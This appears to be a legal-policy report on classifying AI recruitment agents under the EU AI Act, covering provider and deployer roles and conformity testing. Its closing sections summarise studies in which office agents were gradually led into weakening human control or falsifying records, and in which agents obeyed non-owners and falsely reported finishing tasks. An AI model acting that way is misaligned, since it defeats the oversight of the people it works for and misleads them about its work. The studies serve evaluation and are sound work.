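The European Commission gives an almost identical extraction agent as an example of an exempt system. It describes the work as a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks, though either condition would exempt the agent. The agent may also sort degrees into standard categories if it attaches no weight to them.

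The summary agent is the hardest to classify because summarising a CV requires deciding what matters, and the draft has no example of one. The Commission does not consider labelling material as "useful" or "less useful" a narrow task, and it counts "competence profiles that condition shortlisting" as high-risk. An agent that gives the same facts in the same order for every applicant is doing something close to extraction and is probably exempt. An agent that calls an applicant "strong on logistics, short on management experience" is judging the person against the job, so it is high-risk and probably also profiles people.

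The agent company would have a weak argument if it claimed that the summary agent only improves completed human work, the applicant's finished CV. Under paragraph 96, an improvement should not change the legal or economic position of the people it affects, and a summary that leaves out a qualification could keep the applicant from getting an interview.

When all four agents are linked, the package is one high-risk system. The extraction agent is no longer exempt because the ranking agent uses its data. If the extraction agent fails to recognise a foreign degree, the applicant drops down the list even if the ranking agent works perfectly. The high-risk requirements on accuracy and testing therefore have to cover extraction too, which is the best practical argument for paragraph 75.

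Whether the booking agent is separable depends on how the company connects it, even if the software is identical. If a recruiter reads the ranking, chooses ten people and gives their names to the booking agent, the agent only handles logistics, and there is a good case for treating it as separable. If it automatically invites the top ten, its invitations carry out the selection, and the other 190 applicants miss out without anyone having considered them.

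Without the ranking agent, the package could be exempt, provided that its summaries are descriptive and a recruiter reads all of them. But the summary agent would itself be ranking applicants if it listed the most suitable first or answered a recruiter's request for the five best candidates, as a language model normally will. The agent company would have to exclude such requests consistently in its documents, as the intended-purpose test requires, and should preferably make the agent refuse them. Listing applicants by date of receipt and linking each summary to the original CV would also help to show that the package only prepares the recruiter's decision.

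Read literally, paragraph 90 would make even this reduced package high-risk simply because its parts are agents. A competitor could sell the same three functions as conventional AI programs and use the filter for each. Nothing in Article 6(3) supports treating the two products differently.

The general office agent does all four tasks itself, so it has no parts to classify separately. Suppose its documents exclude ranking but allow it to book interviews. Booking interviews falls within Annex III, so the agent company would need the filter. Condition (a) of the filter requires a system "intended to perform a narrow procedural task". An agent that also handles letters, travel and invoices seems unlikely to meet that condition, because it is intended to perform many tasks.

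The agent company could argue that only the agent's tasks within Annex III should count, and that its only such task is booking interviews. This reading is sensible, because nobody is worse off if the agent also books flights, but the draft does not confirm it. Until the Commission confirms it, a provider would be safer excluding recruitment entirely or selling interview booking as a separate product.

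### When the agents belong to different companies

The recruitment package has one designer, but agents increasingly work with other agents that their makers have never tested. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for the Quebec research institute Mila, describes two shared protocols that make this possible. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol is a common way to connect models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent lets agents from different suppliers exchange tasks. Nugteren, who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, distinguishes agents that one provider controls from interactions across company boundaries, where nobody sees the whole system.

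The system's boundary is fairly easy to draw if someone planned the combination. If the agent company advertises its agent together with another firm's CV-scoring agent, the two have a joint high-risk purpose and count as one system. If the employer connects them for recruitment, the combination is still deliberate, although the employer may take on a provider's duties.

Suppose an employer's office agent finds two outside agents through a shared protocol. One, from a document company, returns incomplete applications to the applicants. The other, from the calendar supplier, offers interview slots to people whose files are complete. The ten slots are gone within an hour, so applicants who have to wait for a certificate from abroad cannot get an interview, even though no agent scored or ranked anyone. Each outside agent, considered alone, resembles something that the Commission exempts.

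Paragraph 75 gives no clear answer. Its opening sentence covers systems whose joint outputs materially influence a decision, as these plainly did. But its sentence on agents requires an intended high-risk purpose, and neither outside company intended one. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Irish firm A&L Goodbody, think the joint-outputs test requires intention too, in their summary *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. That reading fits the Act better, because Annex III mostly lists systems "intended to be used" for particular purposes. A regulator might still infer intention from the employer's conduct, since inviting ten people out of 200 is a selection. However, the intended purpose is the provider's, so this would matter only if the employer had become a provider.

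Control may be the most workable test of which agents belong to the same system. The European Commission already relies on it when it leaves an applicant's own CV-writing tool outside the employment rules. By the same logic, agents that one company has chosen and configured to work together would form one system, and an agent acting on another party's instructions would fall outside it. An applicant's agent could then negotiate an interview time with the employer's agent without the two becoming one system.

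Nugteren argues that the draft covers configurations that serve a single high-risk purpose, but not the collective risks of separately controlled agents when no configuration has such a purpose. The brief cites the 2010 Flash Crash, in which trading programs reacted to one another and briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, although none of them malfunctioned. It also cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in which two language models together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when each worked alone.

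The crash is better evidence for Nugteren's point than the experiment, which was about people who deliberately misuse combinations of safe models. The experiment shows that safe models can be unsafe in combination, but not that this happens by accident. Paragraph 75 addresses decisions about individuals, and neither case involved one. Nugteren wants the Commission to consider adding agents above certain thresholds of autonomy or capability to Annex III, because guidelines can only interpret the existing list.

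### Does the rule make every general-purpose model high-risk?

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) read the linked-actions rule much more broadly in *Boiling the Frog*, which mainly presents a benchmark that tests whether a user can lead an office agent, one small request at a time, into making unsafe changes to files. They say that the draft guidance classifies the whole system as high-risk when several AI systems take part in a use through linked actions. They conclude that this "would potentially subject all general-purpose AI models" to the high-risk rules, but note that the guidance is a non-binding draft.

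Their summary omits the condition that the linked actions must serve an intended high-risk purpose. Arthur Cox's account of the same paragraph includes it. Without this condition, two agents that plan a business trip together would be high-risk.

The conclusion also moves from a claim about systems to one about models. Under paragraph 8 of the general principles, only an AI system can be high-risk, and recital 97 of the Act explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Even if the recruitment package is high-risk, the model inside it remains a general-purpose model under Chapter V. The same model might also run a recipe assistant, to which no high-risk duties apply. Bisconti and colleagues draw this distinction just before they make the claim, and their benchmark treats an agent as a combination of a model, its control software and its environment.

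Their example of an employee using a general-purpose agent to filter job applications supports a narrower and much stronger conclusion. They apply paragraph 12 of the draft, on broadly marketed products, and place the provider's duties on the company that supplies the agent. Those duties would apply even if the agent had no linked components. This could affect many of the largest model companies, because they also sell general assistants under their own names, but their duties would not extend to every product that other firms build on their models.

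## Who is the provider and who is the deployer?

The provider of a high-risk agent has far more duties than the deployer, a company that only uses it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #22* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, lists the provider's main duties, including a conformity assessment, a quality management system, technical documentation and registration. A deployer mainly has to follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. An employer that has planned only for a deployer's duties would struggle with a provider's, because it would have to demonstrate the accuracy and security of software it did not write.

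The Act assigns these roles according to what a company does with a particular system, so the same company can be the provider of one agent and the deployer of another, or both for a single agent.

### Six common cases

| Case | Provider of the AI system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| An employer buys a finished agent | The agent company | The employer |
| An agent company builds on another company's model and sells the result | The agent company | Its business customers |
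| A company builds an agent for its own staff | The company | The same company |
| An employee puts an agent together in a no-code builder | The builder's owner or the employer, depending on the name and the purpose | The employer |
| A company assembles an agent from an open-source framework | The company | The same company, if it uses the agent |
| A private person uses an agent at home | The company that sells it | Nobody |

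The first two cases describe the office agent. *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, a guide to agents from the German law blog Digitalisierung & Recht, assigns the roles in the same way. The model company becomes the provider of an agent only if it sells one itself.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act covers deployers in the Union, but their provider can be based anywhere. A Californian company that sells its agent to an employer in Lyon is therefore a provider under the Act.

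A company that builds an agent only for its own staff is also a provider, even if it never sells the agent. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) gives the example of a firm that builds a tool on Meta's open model Llama and offers it to its own team under the company's name. The firm is also the deployer, because the definition of a deployer covers any kind of use. If the tool ranked applicants, the firm would have a provider's duty to assess it and then a deployer's duty to oversee its use.

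It is harder to tell whether a customer who uses a no-code builder is a provider or a deployer. These builders let the customer make an agent without programming, by typing instructions, uploading documents and choosing which applications the agent may use. The Act does not say how much of this work counts as developing a system. Freshfields discusses a similar case, in which an employer gives instructions and its policy documents to a general system such as ChatGPT or Gemini to make an assistant that answers employees' questions about company policies. The employer could be a provider if it puts the assistant into service under its own name or trademark. Freshfields thinks the employer would probably remain a deployer if it only adds its own data and does not rebrand the system.

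Two employers could therefore have identical assistants but different roles because one of them named its assistant after the company. This matters little for a policy assistant, since a provider outside the high-risk class mainly has transparency duties. If the personnel department uses the builder to make a CV ranker, the purpose matters more than the name. An owner that includes a template for shortlisting applicants in the builder's gallery is offering the builder for a high-risk use, and so is a provider of a high-risk system. If the owner consistently excludes recruitment, the employer may become the provider instead.

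An open-source agent framework, such as LangChain, is free code for connecting a model to tools and running it in a loop. The code cannot infer anything without a model, so it is probably not an AI system. The company that adds a model, data and permissions makes the system, and becomes its provider when it puts the system into service under its own name. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences until someone puts them into service as high-risk systems.

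The Act allows one company to be both provider and deployer. *Mind The Gap* (2026) therefore overstates the legal difficulty when it argues that the separation between these roles "collapses" if a deployer wraps an open model in a LangChain loop and connects it to a live database, fundamentally changing what the system can do. The practical difficulty is that one developer can build such an agent in an afternoon, and the employer may not notice that it now has a provider's duties.

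### Private users

Since 4 November 2026, xAI's Grok Bot has been able to make phone calls for its users in the United States. Digitalisierung & Recht reports that xAI's terms make the user the "caller of record" and solely responsible for the call. Under the AI Act, a private person in the EU who used such an agent to call a restaurant would not be a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional activity. The provider would keep its duties, but nobody would have the duties of a deployer. On the blog's narrow reading of the exemption, even a person who uses the agent for a club's business loses it.

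The rules are less clear for some private uses, such as a parent asking an agent to rank ten babysitters. Article 25(1), which turns some customers into providers, covers any "other third-party" as well as deployers, with no exception for private people. Read literally, it could require the parent to carry out a conformity assessment. Lower Saxony's data protection authority, LfD Niedersachsen, describes the private exemption more broadly and says the Act does not apply to people who use AI for exclusively personal purposes. That is the more sensible reading, although a parent who hires a babysitter is also an employer.

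A recruiter who ranks applicants with a private subscription is using it for work, so the exemption for personal use does not apply. Whether the employer is also a deployer is less clear. Freshfields points out that an employer that merely tolerates its staff's use of free browser tools may lack the authority over those tools that the definition of a deployer requires. If the tools are integral to the employees' work, the employer probably has that authority.

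### Three ways to become the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the text as the Digital Omnibus amended it. Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. In each case the system must already be on the market or in service.

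The rule on names applies only to systems that are already high-risk. The Austrian regulator RTR calls a company that puts its name on such a system a "quasi-manufacturer", because it has a maker's duties for a system it did not develop. Employers that buy a recruitment agent may well want applicants to see their own brand on it. Article 25(1)(a) lets the parties allocate the duties differently by contract, so the employer should have the agent company agree in writing to keep them. This exception appears only in the rule on names, so an employer that becomes a provider by modifying a system or changing its purpose cannot avoid the duties by contract.

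A substantial modification is, broadly, a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr thinks this is probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider of the modified system.

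The rule on changed purposes covers systems that were not originally high-risk. In Schnurr's clearest example, a company licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on top of it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a purpose on the Annex III list, even though it has not altered the system technically.

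A consultancy that sets up an agent for an employer could also be a "third-party" under Article 25(1). If it sells its recruitment configuration to several clients under its own name, it is probably the provider. If it only builds the system to one employer's order and the employer runs it under the employer's own name, the employer is more likely to be the provider, because the definition includes anyone who has someone else develop a system.

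Under Article 25(2), the original provider then loses that status for "that specific AI system". The agent company would remain the provider for all its other customers, since only one customer has changed its agent. The original provider must normally help the new one comply. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) considers that this article only partly meets the need for coordination between companies. Schnurr finds that the new provider has no direct duty to tell the original one about the change, so the agent company might not know that it is no longer the provider of a customer's agent.

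### The same ranking under two sets of documents

When the recruiter asks the office agent to rank 200 applicants, the roles depend on how the agent company has described its product.

In Version A, which sets no limits on use, the agent is already high-risk and ranking applicants is already part of its purpose. The recruiter's request changes neither, so the agent company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The employer could still become the provider, for example by connecting a program for scoring video interviews that the agent company's assessment did not cover.

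In Version C, all the agent company's documents exclude hiring, and the agent is not high-risk when the employer buys it. If the employer then uses the agent to rank applicants, the employer gives it a high-risk purpose and becomes the provider. The agent company is no longer the provider for this customer, and it owes the employer no cooperation under Article 25(2) because its documents clearly rule out high-risk uses.

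The software, the recruiter and the applicants are the same in both versions, and only the vendor's wording moves the duties from one company to the other. This affects applicants too, because in Version A the company that must test the ranking for accuracy and bias can also change the agent. In Version C, that duty falls on an employer that probably cannot examine how the agent works, and no one has to give it the documentation. Few employers could complete a conformity assessment under those conditions. From December 2027, the employer will realistically have to stop using the agent for ranking or buy a product that its provider sells for recruitment.

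A vendor can also offer different terms to different customers. An MLex article in CEE Legal Matters discusses a hypothetical in which OpenAI bans CV screening in ChatGPT for everyone except a few large clients. The article suggests that the two offerings could count as separate systems with separate purposes, so ordinary customers would not have to meet high-risk duties. The words "that specific AI system" in Article 25(2) fit this view because they allow one product to have different providers for different customers. But the draft guidelines do not address the case, and a vendor that advertised its large clients' success in hiring would undermine the exclusion for everyone else.

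### Does a recruiter's prompt change the purpose?

An AI system's intended purpose is by definition set by its provider, so strictly speaking a customer cannot change it. Yet Article 25(1)(c) covers customers who do. The definition and the article are consistent if a customer changes the purpose by taking over the provider's role and deciding what the system is for. A single prompt might or might not amount to such a decision.

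If it always did, the consequences would be severe. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb". In a hypothetical case from the CEE Legal Matters article, Microsoft forbids using Copilot to filter job applications, but someone in a company screens CVs with it anyway. The company could become the provider of a high-risk system without its management knowing. A rejected applicant might then discover the screening by requesting their personal data under EU data protection law.

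The Act's text provides a good argument against this result. If every use outside the intended purpose changed that purpose, the Act's separate concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse would cover nothing. An employee who pastes three CVs into the agent against company rules is therefore better described as misusing the agent than as changing its intended purpose.

The argument should not protect an employer merely because it rarely ranks applicants, since two hundred people can lose their chance of a job through one request. A better test is whether someone with authority at the employer has assigned this task to the agent. Standing instructions that describe the ideal applicant, a written procedure for recruiters or a manager's approval would be evidence of that. So would a manager's failure to act after learning that the team relies on the rankings.

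Connecting a mailbox is more deliberate than typing a prompt. An administrator usually has to authorise it, and the connection remains in place for the next task. But the connection alone does not show that an employer intends to rank people, since the employer could connect the applicant mailbox only so that the agent can acknowledge applications. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide for developers, combines the connection and the prompt in an example where connecting a document summariser to hiring records and asking it to rank applicants creates a different use case. The guide advises teams to review the classification whenever they change an agent's purpose, data access, tools or affected users.

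Under Version C, the office agent's instructions explained how to keep it away from applicants' files, so the employer disregarded them by connecting the applicant mailbox. If the employer also knew what the recruiter was using the agent for, there is a strong case for treating the ranking as the employer's own decision. If the administrator connected the mailbox to send acknowledgements and the recruiter acted alone, the employer has a reasonable defence, at least for the first batch of applicants.

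Schnurr discusses a more ordinary case, in which personnel staff rank applicants by hand but use a general assistant to summarise CVs, and some also have it compare applicants systematically. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this use is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider. A low threshold would turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of proportionate duties. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or gave input to the paper series, and companies that sell or use general assistants benefit from a high threshold. Small employers would also benefit, because they are the least able to carry out a conformity assessment.

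Sometimes neither the employer nor the recruiter chooses the high-risk use. A recruiter might ask the agent to fill Thursday's interview slots, and the agent might compare the applicants to decide whom to invite. Schnurr thinks Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour rather than from a decision to deploy them for it. The agent company designed the agent to choose its own steps, so the company should arguably be responsible for the comparison. If the company's documents exclude hiring, that exclusion is also less convincing when the agent evaluates applicants without being asked. Yet the employer gave the agent the files and the power to send invitations, and the Act does not say how to divide responsibility between the employer and the agent company.

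### Who should carry the duties?

Some lawyers think that the user of a general system effectively defines its purpose. Dessislava Savova, a partner at Clifford Chance, told MLex that providers could argue that they did not design their systems for a particular high-risk use, and that failing to prevent a use differs from intending it. On this reading, most of the responsibility passes to the deployer. Similarly, according to Digitalisierung & Recht, an all-purpose agent is not high-risk at first, but a company that uses it to screen applicants can become the provider.

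Under the opposing view, the duties stay with the agent's provider. The European Commission takes this view for broadly marketed systems in paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines. The blog's general statement is therefore right for Version C but conflicts with the draft for Version A.

Both views are persuasive in some cases. A vendor that markets its agent for everything can spread the cost of one assessment over all its customers, but a vendor that has clearly excluded recruitment should not have to assess a use it does not want. The views conflict most over a vendor that only lists functions without mentioning hiring. An employer can reduce its risk by asking such a vendor in writing whether recruitment is part of the agent's purpose. The answer would be one of the provider's "statements" under Article 3(12), and so evidence of that purpose.

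According to a footnote in the same draft, the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which are meant to explain in more detail when each of the three circumstances in Article 25(1) applies. It had not published them by early December 2026. Schnurr wants them to cover agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and systems that a deployer's staff gradually begin to use for high-risk work without any formal decision.

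### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance so that it writes letters in a company's style. A company that does this may become the provider of a new GPAI model, with duties under Chapter V. Whether it is the provider of an AI system is a separate question. Standing instructions, tools and orchestration normally change only the system, though *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that the boundary between model and system is unclear, which makes it uncertain who has which duties.

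The European Commission published guidelines on this question on 18 July 2025 (European Commission, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025). In Schnurr's summary, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' numerical indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

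Companies often do not know how much computing power that was. The guidelines then substitute a third of a fixed threshold:

- For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>.
- For any other GPAI model, the threshold is 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

These limits are high for an ordinary business, as a rough calculation shows. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). Suppose the agent company fine-tunes a model of 70 billion parameters on 50 million tokens of office letters, going through them three times. That takes about 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>8</sup>), or 6.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. This is roughly 1/500 of the lower limit, so the agent company would remain a provider of an AI system only.

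Under recital 109 of the Act, a company that exceeds the limit has duties only for its modification. It can meet these duties, for example, by adding information about its own training data to the existing documentation. Recital 97 exempts models that a company uses purely internally, but Schnurr notes that the exemption does not apply if the use affects people's rights, the process is essential to a service for others, or the model poses systemic risk. An employer that heavily retrained a model to rank applicants could hardly rely on the exemption, because the ranking affects the applicants' rights.

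The guidelines are not binding. In *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final texts, the law firm Orrick expects the guidelines to change as the technology develops. The AI Office has also published answers to frequently asked questions that cover fine-tuning by another company, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

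The limits do not affect the high-risk rules. If an employer fine-tuned the Version C agent's model on its past hiring decisions so that the agent could rank new applicants, the fine-tuning would probably fall far below the limits, and the employer would have no duties as a model provider. But the employer would still be the provider of a high-risk AI system, because it would have changed the agent's purpose.

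## How is conformity assessed, and when must it be repeated?

The provider of a high-risk agent must show that the agent meets the Act's requirements before selling it or putting it into service. Suppose the agent company wants to sell a version of its office agent for ranking job applicants. From 2 December 2027, it would have to complete a conformity assessment before the first sale of that version and repeat the assessment after some later changes. An employer that has become the provider by giving the agent a high-risk purpose would have to do the same.

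### Who carries out the assessment

For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, credit and education, Article 43 leaves the assessment to the agent's provider, under a procedure called internal control. Nobody outside the company has to see the technical documentation before the agent goes on sale. The provider checks that its quality management system, meaning its written rules for designing, testing and correcting its products, meets the Act's requirements. It compares its technical documentation with each legal requirement and confirms that it developed the agent as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark, registers the agent in the EU database and keeps the documentation for ten years.

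The legislators deliberately limited outside assessment at first because, according to Recital 125, professional certifiers had experience of product safety but AI systems pose different risks. That was a reasonable answer to a shortage of qualified assessors, but it makes the rigour of the assessment depend on the company that gains most from passing it.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as an agent that picks wanted people out of camera footage. The provider may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements for the system. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. So far the Commission has recognised a standard only for quality management, so a biometric provider preparing now has to plan to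 use one. Nannini and colleagues found that no member state had formally designated a notified body under the Act by early 2026.

For products under the laws in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law and includes the AI Act's requirements in it. According to recital 20 of the Digital Omnibus, a manufacturer may still rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body if the product's law offers that choice, so Nannini and colleagues are too broad in writing that all these systems will need an outside assessment. Under the Omnibus, a system covered by both annexes follows the product law's procedure. The AI Office usually supervises a system when one corporate group makes both the model and the system. If a system under its supervision needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for that assessment.

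### What the provider has to show

The agent company's file for the ranking version has to cover several subjects:

- Risk management (Article 9). The company identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from intended use and foreseeable misuse, reduces them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
- Data governance (Article 10). It uses relevant and sufficiently representative data and looks for biases that could lead to discrimination.
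- Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV). It describes the agent's design and components and includes dated and signed test reports.
- Accuracy and robustness (Article 15). The agent performs at an appropriate level, and the instructions state that level and how the company measured it.

The file also covers record-keeping, human oversight and security, which matter most once the agent is in use.

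Under Article 9(8), the company must test the agent against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. For example, it might change only the name on a CV and require that the applicant's rank among 200 shift by no more than five places in at least 99% of trials. Because the company sets the figure first, it cannot pick the measure that looks best after seeing the results. The word "probabilistic" shows that the legislators did not expect a system to give the same answer every time or never to fail. But the Act does not specify whether 99% is good enough.

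Data governance is awkward for a company that licenses its model from another company, because it has never seen the training data. It can still test the finished agent on applications like those its customers receive.

### Where the standards stand

A provider may demonstrate compliance in any suitable way, but following a harmonised standard makes this much easier, because authorities must then presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for the AI Act in their Joint Technical Committee 21, at the Commission's request.

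The committee has finished one of the main standards, EN 18286, which covers quality management for providers of AI systems. CEN-CENELEC announced its publication in July (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption of conformity applies only after the Commission has reviewed a standard against the Act and cited it in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July and that this citation made it applicable on 14 October 2026.

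EN 18286 covers how the agent company organises its work, but not how well the agent ranks applicants. Standards on the agent itself were still drafts in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a fact sheet from Luxembourg's government portal.

| Standard | Subject | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft |
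| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | Draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias; datasets | Draft |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Draft |

The standards bodies have shortened their procedure to catch up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a late draft skip the final vote if the enquiry, a consultation of national members and stakeholders, has a positive result. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, so even a correct comment that a draft overlooks agents might not affect the first edition.

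Nannini and colleagues report that the measure covers six drafts, with a target of late 2026. If the committee publishes them early in 2027 and the Commission's review again takes about three months, agent companies would have roughly half a year to apply them before December 2027. This timeline may be optimistic, since the risk management draft alone had received more than 400 requests for reconsideration.

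Even a finished standard will leave the provider to decide how much risk is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of prEN 18228 issued for enquiry in May, sets requirements for test plans, testing in real-world conditions and test reports. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The agent company will therefore still have to defend its own threshold for ranking errors.

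No title on the Luxembourg list and no clause heading in the risk management draft mentions agents, but some drafts do deal with features that agents have. According to Nannini and colleagues, the risk management draft requires the provider to consider how autonomous a system is, and the cybersecurity draft gives the example of an email assistant that needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. They find that the drafts do not cover three features that a general agent may have and a fixed CV ranker lacks: delegation to other agents, memory that builds up from one session to the next, and the ability to discover tools while running.

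A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, gives no presumption of conformity under the Act. Nannini and colleagues explain that the standard covers risks to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to people outside it, such as the applicants.

### Why open-ended agents are hard to test

Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with *k* tools that makes *n* calls can make them in up to *k<sup>n</sup>* different sequences. With 20 tools and five calls, that is 20<sup>5</sup>, or 3.2 million. Testing each one once, at one per second, would take 37 days, and a sixth call would extend that to about two years. These totals do not include variations in what the recruiter asks or what the CVs contain.

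Small errors also add up over a long task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and a task takes 50 steps, the chance that every step succeeds is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 60%. For 99% of such tasks to be free of errors, each step would have to succeed about 99.98% of the time, which allows one error in 5,000 steps. The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never corrects itself. Real agents repair some of their mistakes, so they may do better than 60%, but a single misreading of the job description can spoil every later step.

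Rare failures require many tests. Suppose the agent company wants to show that its agent fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* runs without a failure would be 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. To have 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the company needs enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

So the company needs about 3,000 runs without a single failure. If one run fails, it needs about 4,700 in total. The runs must also be independent. If the company ranks the same 200 CVs 3,000 times, it learns how the agent treats those 200 people and little about anyone else. With a new batch of 200 for every run, it would need 600,000 CVs.

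The number of sequences is the most striking of these figures but matters least in law. The Act requires probabilistic thresholds, which a provider can meet by sampling, and the 3,000 runs are enough whether the agent has three tools or 300. An unlimited purpose is a bigger obstacle to testing than a large number of tools, because the sample must resemble real use. A company that sells a ranking agent can collect applications from different trades and countries. A company that sells an agent "for any office task" does not know what to collect, because next month a customer might connect it to a payroll database.

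The agent company can make the task much easier by limiting the version that ranks applicants. For example, it could give the agent only three tools, for reading the applications, reading the job description and saving a list. Ordinary code would load the files, so the model would take five steps instead of 50.

| | Open-ended office agent | Limited ranking version |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 20 | 3 |
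| Possible sequences of five calls | 3.2 million | 243 |
| Steps per task | 50 | 5 |
| Tasks without an error, at 99% per step | About 60% | About 95% |
| Clean runs needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 3,000 |
| What the sample has to represent | Any task that customers might try | Job applications |

Removing a tool also rules out some failures. The limited version has no tool for sending email, so it cannot send a rejection by mistake, and an engineer can confirm this by checking its permissions. Telling the model not to send email would give much weaker assurance, because the model might not follow the instruction. The drawback is that the recruiter, who wanted one agent to rank 200 applicants and send the rejections, now has to send them some other way.

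The company can also improve its sample by testing with real applicants before the sale. Article 60 allows this for Annex III systems for up to six months, extendable once, if the provider meets safeguards such as getting the national authority's approval of the test plan. The Omnibus extended this option to AI systems in Annex I products.

### What tests of agents have found

Few agent makers publish evidence that could support a conformity assessment. Nannini and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which surveyed 30 agents on the market and found that fewer than 10% of developers reported an external safety evaluation.

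The benchmark in *Boiling the Frog*, by Bisconti and colleagues, is closer to what a provider would need because it tests agents in a simulated office. In most of its 157 scenarios, a simulated employee begins with harmless requests, such as summarising a document or correcting a figure, and later asks for a change that would weaken a safeguard or falsify a record. The agent can list, read and write files in an isolated workspace, and it fails only if a file ends up in an unsafe state that the researchers defined beforehand. Fixed rules and a separate model judged the files, and that model was shown neither the agent's reply nor the identity of the model being tested.

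Across nine models, the agents made the unsafe change in 44.4% of 1,403 scored cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, at 92.9%. The agents did worst in scenarios about removing human control over AI systems, averaging 93.3%, with no model below 70%. In the 20 scenarios based on the AI Act's high-risk areas, rates ranged from 10% to 100%. These figures may be too low, because the researchers counted unclear cases as safe, and for one model those made up 42% of the total.

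Bisconti and colleagues also ran some of the models in other agent software. GPT-5.3 Codex made the unsafe change in 23.1% of cases in the researchers' own software, but in only 3.8% when it ran through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But there it also made almost none of the harmless changes the user wanted, so it was safe mainly because it did little. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose slightly, from 20.5% to 24.4%, when it ran through Claude Code. A provider therefore cannot rely on a safety score for the model alone. It has to test the agent it sells, and check in the same test that the agent still does its job.

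The benchmark's simulated employees steer the agent towards a harmful change, so its results are evidence about foreseeable misuse, which Article 9 also requires providers to consider. A recruiter under pressure to fill a post could plausibly push an agent in the same way. The benchmark does not estimate how often an office agent goes wrong in ordinary use, or measure whether a ranking is fair or accurate. Its 20 high-risk scenarios are also far too few to support a declaration of conformity. If a model passed all 20, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would still be about 14%. Several of the models were small and cheap, so the average is weak evidence about the best agents on sale.

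Nannini and colleagues describe a red-teaming study in which Shapira and colleagues deliberately tried to make deployed agents misbehave. The agents had email, persistent memory and command-line access. Some obeyed people who were not their owners, and some reported that they had finished a task when the system's state showed they had not. This supports the choice to score files instead of replies. An agent company that tested its ranking version by asking the agent whether it had read all 200 applications could get a false yes.

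### Which changes require a new assessment

A conformity assessment covers the agent as it was when assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the agent stays with its existing customer. Under Article 3(23), a change after market entry is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. The provider therefore does not need a new assessment for a large change it planned and assessed beforehand, or for an unplanned change that affects neither compliance nor the intended purpose.

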